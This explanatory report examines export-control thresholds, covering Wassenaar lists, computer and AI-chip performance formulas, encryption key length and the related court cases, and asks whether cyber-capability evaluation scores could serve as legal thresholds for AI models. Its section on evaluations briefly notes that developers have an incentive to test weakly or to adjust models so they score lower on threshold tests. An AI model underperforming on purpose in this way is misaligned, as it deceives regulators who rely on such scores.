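# Controlling AI capabilities by technical threshold: the Wassenaar export-control model and cyber-offensive AI

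## Export control lists and AI capability tests

An export control is a law that requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave a country. Governments use these laws to keep weapons away from buyers they distrust. They also apply them to dual-use products, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Governments publish control lists so that exporters know what needs a licence. The numbered entries on these lists describe items by measurable characteristics, such as diameter, purity or operations per second.

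Governments have begun to apply export controls to artificial intelligence, in large part because of the risk of cyberattacks. Some AI models can find flaws in computer systems and use them to break in. The same models write ordinary software, draft letters and help with homework, so controlling a whole model also restricts its harmless uses. In principle, a control list could instead name the one dangerous capability, set a measurable threshold for it, and require a licence only above that threshold. Whether anyone can write such an entry depends on how control lists work and what tests of AI models measure.

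### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international export control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states with a small secretariat in Vienna. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, it replaced COCOM, a Cold War export control committee with an East-West focus, which its members dissolved in March 1994. The founding states agreed to create the Arrangement in December 1995 in Wassenaar, near The Hague, and it began work in 1996 with 33 members. The United States, Russia, Ukraine and India are members today, but China is not.

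The Arrangement's members agree on the text of two lists, and each member then puts the text into its own law and decides which exports to allow. The Arrangement itself issues no licences and imposes no penalties. A plenary of all members, which normally meets every December, changes the lists by consensus, so any one of the 42 can block a new entry. Members also update their national lists at different times. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page carries the text agreed in December 2025, with a warning that the date of effect varies from state to state. One edition of Global Affairs Canada's guide to export controls included changes only up to the lists of December 2023.

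The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use. The Dual-Use List has nine categories, including electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, and aerospace.

### Inside a control entry

ML1, the first item on the British military list, has all the usual parts of an entry. In the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), the item is firearms and the technical parameter is calibre. The entry covers smooth-bore weapons under 20 mm, and other firearms and automatic weapons up to 12.7 mm. A technical note defines a "gun-mounting" as a fixture designed to mount a gun on a ground vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure. Much of the entry consists of exclusions, including handguns specially designed for slaughtering or tranquillising animals, and firearms that launch a tethered projectile, without explosive or communications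 link, to a range of 500 m or less.

The calibre in ML1 only determines which entry a weapon falls under, since larger guns are covered by the next entry, ML2. In most dual-use entries, the number determines whether a product needs a licence at all. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs American dual-use controls, gives the example of entry 2A226, which covers valves that have a nominal size of at least 5 mm, have a bellows seal, and are wholly made of or lined with aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel, or an alloy with more than 60% nickel by weight. A valve must meet all three conditions, so a 4 mm valve is outside the entry.

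This entry comes from the nuclear suppliers' regime, not Wassenaar, but the method is the same. The drafters wanted to control valves for uranium enrichment plants, where nickel and aluminium resist the corrosive gas. They defined the valves by three properties that an exporter can check with callipers and a certificate from the metal supplier, without having to work out what the buyer intends. The properties are a proxy, meaning that they are easy to measure and stand in for what matters.

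### Software, technology and two elastic phrases

Control lists started with physical goods, and their drafters extended them to related software and technology. Each category of the Dual-Use List has a section for software and another for technology, which the British list defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods or software. Sending a file can be an export under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the EU's dual-use control law, which says that a company exports software when it makes the software available electronically to people outside the Union.

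Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains in a guide to export controls on AI that software can fall under control in two ways. Some software has its own entry on the control list, with technical parameters. Other software is controlled because its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item.

Much depends on the phrase "specially designed", which BIS illustrates with a garage door opener. One American entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. A garage door opener sends an encoded electrical signal and could, with some ingenuity, set off a charge. BIS puts it outside the entry because its range is short, its encoding is simple, and nothing its designers gave it is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance the entry describes. A device with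 a longer range, stronger encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would be inside. Coverage therefore depends on what the designers built into the product, and the possibility of misuse alone is not enough. SIPRI notes that some national authorities apply the phrase more strictly than others.

The corresponding term for technology is "required", which limits control to information that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". This may include the blueprint for the valve's bellows seal, but it excludes the factory's staff handbook. Under the General Technology Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), required technology stays under control even when it can also be used for an uncontrolled product.

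Both phrases are hard to apply to a general AI model. Brockmann thinks that algorithms, training data and trained models could all count as software or technology, and he reports that many states are unclear about how to apply the rules to them. He expects basic learning algorithms to fail the "required" criterion in most cases because their uses are so broad. A model trained on a curated military data set is easier to classify because its intended use is evident from the data. General-purpose models are harder because a model that writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) usually does so with much of the same learning that lets it write and repair other programs. The "required" criterion covers only a portion of a product, and such a model has no separate portion that its developer could withhold from export. A small add-on trained only on hacking tasks might qualify, but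 the model underneath it probably would not unless a new entry named it directly.

### What publication releases

Large exemptions apply to every category. The General Technology Note exempts basic scientific research, technology "in the public domain", and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note, in the EU version that EU Monitor reproduces, overrides the software sections of all nine categories. It exempts software that is generally available to the public, software in the public domain, and the minimum code needed to install, run and maintain goods already approved for export.

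Under the public-domain exclusion, software or technology published without restriction is not controlled. The exclusion has a practical basis, since no licensing office can recall what anyone may copy, and a principled one in the freedom of research. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose learned numbers anyone can download and run, may therefore put the model entirely outside the list's controls.

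### Catch-all clauses

A list with exact numerical thresholds does not cover products just under a threshold or products its drafters did not foresee. Governments fill these gaps with catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user, or because the government has issued a notice.

Article 4 of the EU regulation controls unlisted items according to their end use, and an exporter's duties depend on what it knows. If the national authority has told the exporter that an item is or may be intended for one of the specified uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter is itself aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 member states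 as having done so, Belgium only in part. An exporter with such grounds must seek a licence in Austria but not in Germany, France or the Netherlands.

The named uses cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to deliver them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. They do not include breaking into a bank or a hospital network. Article 5 also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning tools specially designed for covert surveillance of people, where the likely use is internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Another SIPRI paper found that governments had made only limited use of this article. A firm that sold an unlisted hacking model to a ransomware gang, in a country under no embargo, would probably fall under neither article. A member state could still intervene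 under a separate power that, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers unlisted items for reasons of public security. Wassenaar members have agreed on a narrower minimum. A 2003 statement, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018), deals only with military end use in embargoed destinations.

American law relies more on notices. BIS can write to a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, and require a licence for specific items going to specific destinations or customers. A rule from BIS (2008) set out what a company must do if the letter arrives when the goods are already in transit, and confirmed that BIS can impose these requirements on items that are on no control list. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement, according to guidance from BIS (2024).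 The same guidance describes the Entity List, which restricts trade by end user. It publicly names foreign parties, and anyone who deals with them in goods under American jurisdiction must follow the requirements set for each party.

Is-informed letters let BIS act quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before the formal rule of 7 October that restricted chip exports to China. A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with an identical product may keep selling it, at least until BIS sends another letter or publishes a rule.

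Catch-all clauses spare the drafter from specifying the dangerous item, but they require someone to know something about the transaction. That is workable for a crate shipped to a named consignee. When strangers download a model or use it through an online account, the exporter may know very little about them, so controls must again rely more on the list.

### What a capability evaluation measures

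A capability evaluation scores how well an AI model performs some class of tasks under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might set up a web server on an isolated network, leave a well-known kind of flaw in it, and place a secret string of characters in a file that only the administrator can read. The model passes if it obtains the string and prints it, and a short script can check the answer.

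A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the evaluator adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. Here the scaffold passes the model's commands to a terminal, feeds the output back, and records what the model has tried. The evaluator also sets a budget, perhaps 200 commands, two hours or fifty dollars of computing, and decides how many attempts to allow. Elicitation is the work of getting the model's best performance through better prompts and tools, extra training or more attempts.

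One server is thin evidence, so evaluators assemble many tasks and report a success rate. That rate depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose a model solves each task with probability *p* on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the model has a *p* = 0.2 chance of solving each task on every attempt, it scores 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten. But if the 20% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one that the model solves four times in ten and one that it never solves, ten attempts give just under 50%. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore have very different ten-attempt scores. Which score matters depends on whether an attacker can retry unnoticed, in which case it is the ten-attempt score, or sets off an alarm with the first failure,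 in which case it is the single-attempt score.

Chance also affects test scores. If a model solves 8 of 40 tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of a wider class, the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that class runs from about 8% to 32%. A legal threshold of 25% would fall inside that interval. Using more tasks would narrow it, but the test would cost more.

Test results are also asymmetric, which may matter more to a regulator than the statistics. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves only that it did not do it with the scaffold and budget used. An exporter who wants to avoid needing a licence therefore has an incentive to put little effort into testing, and a regulator cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testing was inadequate.

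### Four tests for a parameter

A manufacturer sets a chip's rated speed when it makes the chip, and the rating is the same for every buyer. An AI model's capability score depends on several parts of the test, including the model itself. Can such a score serve as a legal threshold in the same way as a chip's rated speed?

People who study export controls have long treated definition as a weak point. In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Evans (2009) identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on such controls: that states can know whom to direct them against, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items. Wassenaar's criteria for choosing dual-use items, which date from 1994, include the ability to make "a clear and objective specification of the item". They also include whether the item is available from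 outside the member states and whether members can control its export effectively. A number attached to an AI model must pass three practical tests to count as a clear and objective specification, and a fourth to show that it is worth controlling.

1. Is the parameter fixed in the artefact? A valve's diameter stays put after the sale. A model's score can rise when the buyer writes a better scaffold or trains the model further.
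2. Can an exporter compute it before export? The duty to apply for a licence falls on the exporter, who needs an answer before the product leaves, at a bearable cost and without access to secret tests.
3. Do two laboratories get the same answer? If the exporter's laboratory finds 18% and the government's finds 31%, a court has no obvious way to say whether the exporter broke the law.
4. Does it track the harm? The parameter should be high for the products that make attacks easier and low for the rest, and it should stay that way as the technology changes.

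The valve entry passes the first three tests. On the fourth, it relies on the fact that enrichment gas corrodes most other metals, which will not change. A capability score is strongest on the fourth test. It comes closer to the harm than any physical measurement of a model could, because the evaluation consists of small attacks, although a practice server with a planted flaw is still fairly different from a defended network. The score does worse on the other three tests because it depends on the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, none of which is transferred with the model.

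## Computers and AI chips: control by calculated performance

Computers resemble AI models more closely than any other product on the control lists. A bank and a weapons laboratory can use the same machine, and the most powerful machine this year will be ordinary a few years later. Governments have nonetheless controlled computers by a single calculated number since 1991. They have used three formulas for it: one until 2006, a simpler replacement, and a separate one for AI chips.

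### Composite Theoretical Performance

The first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The full method fills several pages of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced it. An exporter first worked out the effective rate of each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit. The next step was to multiply that rate by an adjustment for word length (*WL*), the number of bits the element handles in one operation:

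*L* = 1/3 + *WL*/96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter then added the elements together from fastest to slowest, counting the first in full. Each further element counted at 75% if it shared memory. Elements with separate memories counted for less as their number grew, down to 30% or less beyond the 256th.

The limits rose fast. The United States raised its control level on national security grounds from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998. In 2002 the President raised the threshold for high-performance computers to 190,000 MTOPS, which was the last increase under this formula according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2006). BIS had trouble updating its regulations to match, and one provision on licence processing kept an old figure of 500 MTOPS for years because officials repeatedly overlooked it.

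By then the formula was ranking computers in the wrong order. BIS worried most about vector computers, expensive machines that were especially valuable for national security work because they apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. Ordinary processors had meanwhile gained extensions for sound and video, which perform several short operations at a time. If such a processor could do four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation, and each counted as half, its rating rose from 1 to 4 × ½ = 2, although it ran physics calculations no faster. BIS found that counting these short operations overstated scientific capability by up to a factor of two, so cheap off-the-shelf systems appeared equal to special-order supercomputers.

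The calculation had also become very difficult. It sometimes required secret details of a computer's design, and even experts who had those details struggled to agree on the result, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). Since 1999, experts had suggested alternatives, such as simply counting processors or including the speed of the memory and of the connections between processors in the calculation. The bureau concluded that all of these raised problems of definition or required even more secret data.

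### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a new formula in 2005, and Wassenaar's members adopted it that December. A committee of industry and government experts had developed it. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is based only on additions and multiplications of numbers with 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations use. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock frequency by the number of such operations the processor can complete per cycle. This gives the peak rate *R*. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight *W* and adds up the results:

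APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Performance is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), each equal to a trillion adjusted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. BIS based the 0.9 on how vector computers performed in important applications and on a standard benchmark, and called the 0.3 "a rough approximation". A technical note defines a vector processor by its hardware, including at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. The sound and video extensions of 2006 did not meet this definition, so processors with them kept the lower weight.

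The guide's examples include AMD's Opteron processor, which ran at 2.6 GHz and completed two operations per cycle, for a peak of 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives a rating of 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 Opterons, joined by a network of Cray's own design, was rated at about 1.6 WT, about twice the first control limit of 0.75 WT. The same 1,024 processors in four-processor servers connected by ordinary Ethernet cable would be rated at 0.00624 WT, the figure for one server, because exporters using the formula do not add up machines joined by standard networks.

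BIS could do little about this seemingly large gap, because Chinese builders had already put clusters of ordinary processors on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. BIS took that capacity into account when it chose 0.75 WT. It meant the limit for special-order machines that a few countries could still withhold.

### A limit that follows the market

Wassenaar's members have raised the computer limit at least six times since 2006, most recently from 29 WT to 70 WT.

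| Agreed by members | In force in the US | Limit (WT) | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | April 2006 | 0.75 | New formula; clusters already available abroad |
| December 2009 | June 2011 | 1.5 | Keep control of leading computers, release older ones |
| December 2011 | July 2012 | 3.0 | Commercial processors with eight cores |
| December 2013 | August 2014 | 8.0 | More cores, each with faster 64-bit arithmetic |
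| December 2015 | September 2016 | 12.5 | Annual revision of the lists |
| December 2021 | March 2023 | 70 | Commercial servers approaching 29 WT |

The increases took between seven and eighteen months to reach American law. The first took the longest, and BIS put it into force with the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). Each increase also required a report to Congress 60 days in advance.

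Commercial products drove most of the changes. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the doubling of the limit to 3.0 WT to eight-core processors, which two manufacturers had announced in spring 2010. The same rule ended a control on fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part fails. These had once been a speciality of military aerospace and telecommunications but were commonplace by 2012. The bureau again cited more cores in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014), and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) brought the limit to 12.5 WT.

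The limit rose from 29 to 70 WT because large servers with 32 processor sockets had come close to the old limit and would probably pass it with the next generation of processors. Banks, hospitals and genetic researchers wanted these servers for their databases. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), members expected 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth before the next adjustment. BIS predicted no change in the number of licence applications, since the new limit only kept pace with the technology.

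The threshold rose 93-fold in 17 years, from 0.75 to 70 WT, doubling about every two and a half years. A few years after 2006, anyone could freely export a computer that had needed a licence that year, though it could still run the calculations that had worried officials. The threshold marks the performance level above which governments can still hope to deny a computer to someone, and that level depends on what is for sale.

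### Total processing performance and performance density

APP is of little use for AI chips. Developers train and run neural networks mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because the networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic. These short operations add nothing to a chip's APP rating, and a chip without 64-bit arithmetic rates zero however fast it is. BIS dropped short operations from the computer formula in 2006 because counting them brought "no offsetting benefit to national security", but in 2022 it added a chip entry based on them.

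That entry, 3A090, dates from October 2022 and applies under American law only. BIS rewrote it a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with two parameters:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.
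- Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the rating by quoting operations of a different length. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second can typically perform 200 trillion 8-bit ones, and both figures give a rating of 1,600.

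The entry has two paragraphs, .a for the strongest chips and .b for the next tier. Export Compliance Daily reported the limits in 2023:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the limit of 4,800. Its area is about 826 mm², which gives a density of 6.0, so it would need a licence on that ground as well.

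Nvidia's H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion such operations. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. It could still need a licence, because the last row of the table applies from 1,600 upwards. To avoid that, its density must be below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 740 mm². The H20 measures about 814 mm², so its density is 2.9. A 700 mm² chip with the same performance would have needed a licence.

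### Chips designed to the limit

Nvidia has designed chips for China around each version of the entry. In the 2022 version, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a performance figure equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 in a similar way from the H100, the A100's much faster successor. Slower connections are a drawback when thousands of chips train one model together, but each A800 still did arithmetic as fast as an A100.

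BIS responded in October 2023 by removing connection speed from the entry. It kept the performance limit (National Law Review, 2023), so the A800 and H800 now needed licences on performance alone. BIS said that some chips below the old limits had still been useful for training AI. It also added performance density, which the law firm Baker McKenzie said was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones with the same combined power.

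If a designer cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density as before, so each would still need a licence. Cutting it into four would give each chip a TPP of 1,248, which is below the floor of 1,600, so none would need a licence under the entry. However, a buyer of these smaller chips needs more connections, boards and power for the same work, so the rule raises the buyer's costs even when no licence is required.

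Some gaming chips are rated as high as data-centre chips, and Baker McKenzie reports that BIS excluded some of them from the 2023 entry. The exclusion depends on whether a chip is for data centres, so even this entry does not rely on numbers alone.

Nvidia next responded to the controls with the H20. In April 2025 the government notified Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for export to China, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips. The H20 has faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model, but neither TPP nor performance density measures it. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences.

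### American chip controls in late 2026

Entry 3A090 remains the basis of American chip controls, but a customer in China can rent chips in another country without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the latest rule as a way to close this route. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

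The rule adds a new kind of threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This is the capacity of about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. The threshold applies wherever the data centre is. If several sites share their workload as a unified whole, their capacity counts together.

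The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre in a third country that starts with permitted customers needs a licence if it later provides that much capacity to Chinese ones. The requirement also applies to chips inside foreign-made products, however small their share of the value. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

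The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Most of the January 2025 rule, which had added model weights to the control list using training compute as the parameter, is gone.

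Chip factories depend on the designer to tell them what a chip can do, so BIS requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is not on an approved list.

### The four tests applied to hardware

A good parameter is fixed in the product, can be computed before export, comes out the same in two laboratories, and tracks the harm. Hardware ratings are easy to compute before export and to reproduce because nobody has to run the machine. The guide to APP requires a rating to be simple, auditable and independent of software, and exporters can usually calculate it from published sales literature. Its conventions settle most doubtful cases in advance, for example by counting the mode with the highest rating if a computer has several. TPP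 takes one multiplication, and an exporter who also knows the chip's area can work out the density. The new data-centre threshold is harder to apply because an exporter has to find out who owns the data centre's customers and how much capacity they rent.

The first test is less straightforward. A chip's rating stays the same after the sale if the buyer cannot change the hardware. Some manufacturers sell computers that run faster once the customer pays an extra fee. BIS assumes that only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the extra speed, so it rates these computers as shipped and requires a new calculation when they are unlocked. Chips with circuits that the buyer can reconfigure are harder to rate, because their speed depends on what the buyer does with them. For these, the guide relies on the manufacturer's experience. An AI model is more like a reconfigurable chip than an ordinary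 processor, because its buyer can also raise its performance after the sale.

Even when the chips are fixed, the buyer decides how many to connect. This problem has come up under every formula. CTP discounted additional elements, APP leaves out clusters on standard networks, and BIS added first performance density and then a limit for linked data centres. On the day the newest limit took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators of several sites to assess whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

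On the fourth test, the simplicity of the ratings is a drawback. BIS acknowledges in its guide that better software can double a computer's performance on some applications, and that no simple rating can reflect this. The choice of operation can also go out of date, as it did when AI made short operations important again.

The regulator gets a mixed result when companies design chips to the limit. By TPP, the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's performance, so the 2023 rule kept much faster chips off the open Chinese market. But the rule did not restrict memory, so Nvidia could offer better memory while reducing arithmetic performance. AI developers would have a similar choice under a capability threshold, since they can adjust a model to score lower on the tests used for the threshold.

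## Encryption: a key-length threshold for software

Most software has no equivalent of a chip's rated speed, so entries for it on control lists usually describe what it does or refer to a listed machine. The main exception is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments have controlled encryption by key length since the 1990s.

### Entry 5.A.2

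Wassenaar's entry 5.A.2, numbered 5A002 in American and EU law, covers products designed or modified to use cryptography to keep data confidential, if the key is longer than a set length. It does not cover products that use cryptography only to confirm a user's identity or to sign documents.

The limit depends on the type of system. A symmetric system uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. An asymmetric system uses two mathematically related keys, so a user can publish one and keep the other secret. Its security depends on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. BIS's *Key Length* gives the limits:

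| System | What an attacker must do | Controlled above |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Find the key, if necessary by trying every one | 56 bits |
| Asymmetric, such as RSA | Split a large number into its prime factors | 512 bits |
| Asymmetric, such as Diffie-Hellman | Compute a discrete logarithm in a finite field | 512 bits |
| Asymmetric, on an elliptic curve | Compute a discrete logarithm on the curve | 112 bits |

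A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a machine that tests *r* keys per second needs at most 2^*n*/*r* seconds to find it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys per second. For a 56-bit key, the longest possible search takes

2^56 / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days.

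Each extra bit doubles the time. On the same machine, the limits look like this:

| Key length | Longest search |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9.3 days |
| 57 bits | 18.5 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

Asymmetric systems need longer keys than symmetric ones because mathematicians know shortcuts for attacking them. The best general attack on an *n*-bit elliptic curve takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, so 112 bits gives 2^56, which matches the symmetric limit. Factoring difficulty doesn't convert to a symmetric key length as simply, but 512 bits was also close to what attackers could manage, and an international team factored a number of that length in 1999. Some newer systems, designed to withstand quantum computers, depend on other mathematical problems. Wassenaar's members control these by naming the problem, without specifying a key length.

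### An exact number with little bearing on harm

Key length has most of the practical advantages of a valve's diameter as a control threshold. It is part of the product's design, so it doesn't change when a customer buys a faster computer. An exporter can read it in the specification, and any two laboratories will find the same figure. BIS excludes parity bits, which only detect errors, from the count. A key for DES, the American government's encryption standard from 1977, occupies 64 bits, but eight of them are parity bits, so its length is 56 bits, which is at the limit but not over it.

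A key-length threshold is weak because key length has little to do with harm. Governments wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and whether a product hindered this depended mostly on who used it. A 128-bit key can protect a bank's customers or a drug dealer's messages. Key length is also an unreliable measure of secrecy. In 1995 two Berkeley students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found that the Netscape browser generated its keys from guessable values such as the time of day, so an attacker could find even a 128-bit key quickly.

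Companies also designed products to stay just within the limit, as Nvidia later did with chips. Netscape offered 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, which gave all foreign customers weaker protection, including those whose messages no government had reason to read. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted 512-bit "export-grade" keys after the rules that led to them had ended, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

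A cyber capability score measures something much closer to the harm than key length does, but two laboratories may not agree on the score.

### Bernstein and Junger

Until the end of 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a munition. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, moved it to the dual-use list in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), but still did not let exporters use the ordinary exemption for published software. Anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but posting the same code on the internet required a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an email encryption program, and rebuilt the program.

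BIS's current regulation, *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, retains the government's justification that the controls apply because of the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", regardless of any ideas the code may also convey. Two lawsuits challenged this distinction between function and expression.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), arguing that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On that view, the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts rarely allow.

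A district court agreed with him, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that code does not lose its protection as speech because it can also run a computer. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on open-ended national security grounds, had no firm deadline for deciding, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. They limited the ruling to source code and did not decide whether it also covered object code, the version that machines run. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules. The suit ended in 2003 without a decision on the new rules.

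Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, sued for the right to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But the court also said that national security could outweigh this protection, and it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules. So neither lawsuit produced a lasting appeals court ruling that export controls on published code are unconstitutional.

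### The relaxation of 2000 and the rules today

The White House announced a new encryption policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit. EFF credits the case with helping bring about the change. Commercial interests mattered too, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) promised American companies new opportunities in the global market.

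The new rule allowed companies to export encryption products with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, usually after a technical review. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. The rule kept restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could lengthen the keys in a product that had already passed review if a corporate official certified that nothing else in its cryptography had changed.

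Published source code needed no review if its users owed no fee or royalty on products they built with it. The author only had to send the bureau the code or its internet address. Posting the code online did not alone count as knowingly making a forbidden export, even if someone in an embargoed country downloaded it.

In December 1998, Wassenaar's members agreed on a separate exemption for ordinary commercial products, called the mass-market note. It covers products that the public can buy without restriction and install without substantial help from the supplier, if users cannot easily change the cryptography. The note at first covered only keys of up to 64 bits. In 2002 BIS extended it to longer keys, following a change at Wassenaar.

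Governments kept raising the computer threshold as products improved, but for encryption they kept the limit in the main entry at 56 bits and widened the exemptions. Nearly every phone and browser now uses keys longer than 56 bits, but the exemptions mean that hardly any seller needs an individual licence.

BIS later released published object code from control as well, if it was mass-market software or its source code was also public. Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software* quotes the reason, which is that anyone can download public software without restriction. This is an argument that control is futile, so it would apply equally to a published program that only did harm.

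Today published encryption source code is outside the American export regulations, even if its author charges royalties for commercial use. Authors must notify BIS only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* explains that a product is not outside the regulations merely because it contains published code. BIS treats the product as a new item and assesses it as a whole. By the same logic, a company that trained an open-weight model further for hacking and sold it privately could not avoid controls merely because the original model was published.

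### Are model weights speech?

Both sides of the debate over AI models draw on the encryption cases. In June 2026, EFF cited the principle that "code is speech" in opposing the American export controls on two Claude models, although it accepted that real cyber risks might justify limited rules. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes instead that the debates after the lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. The cases themselves support a middle position, in which source code has constitutional protection but the government may still be able to regulate what the code does.

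In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails, much as an editor does. He adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. An essay in Lawfare, an American legal publication, goes further, describing language models as models of "pure speech". It would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

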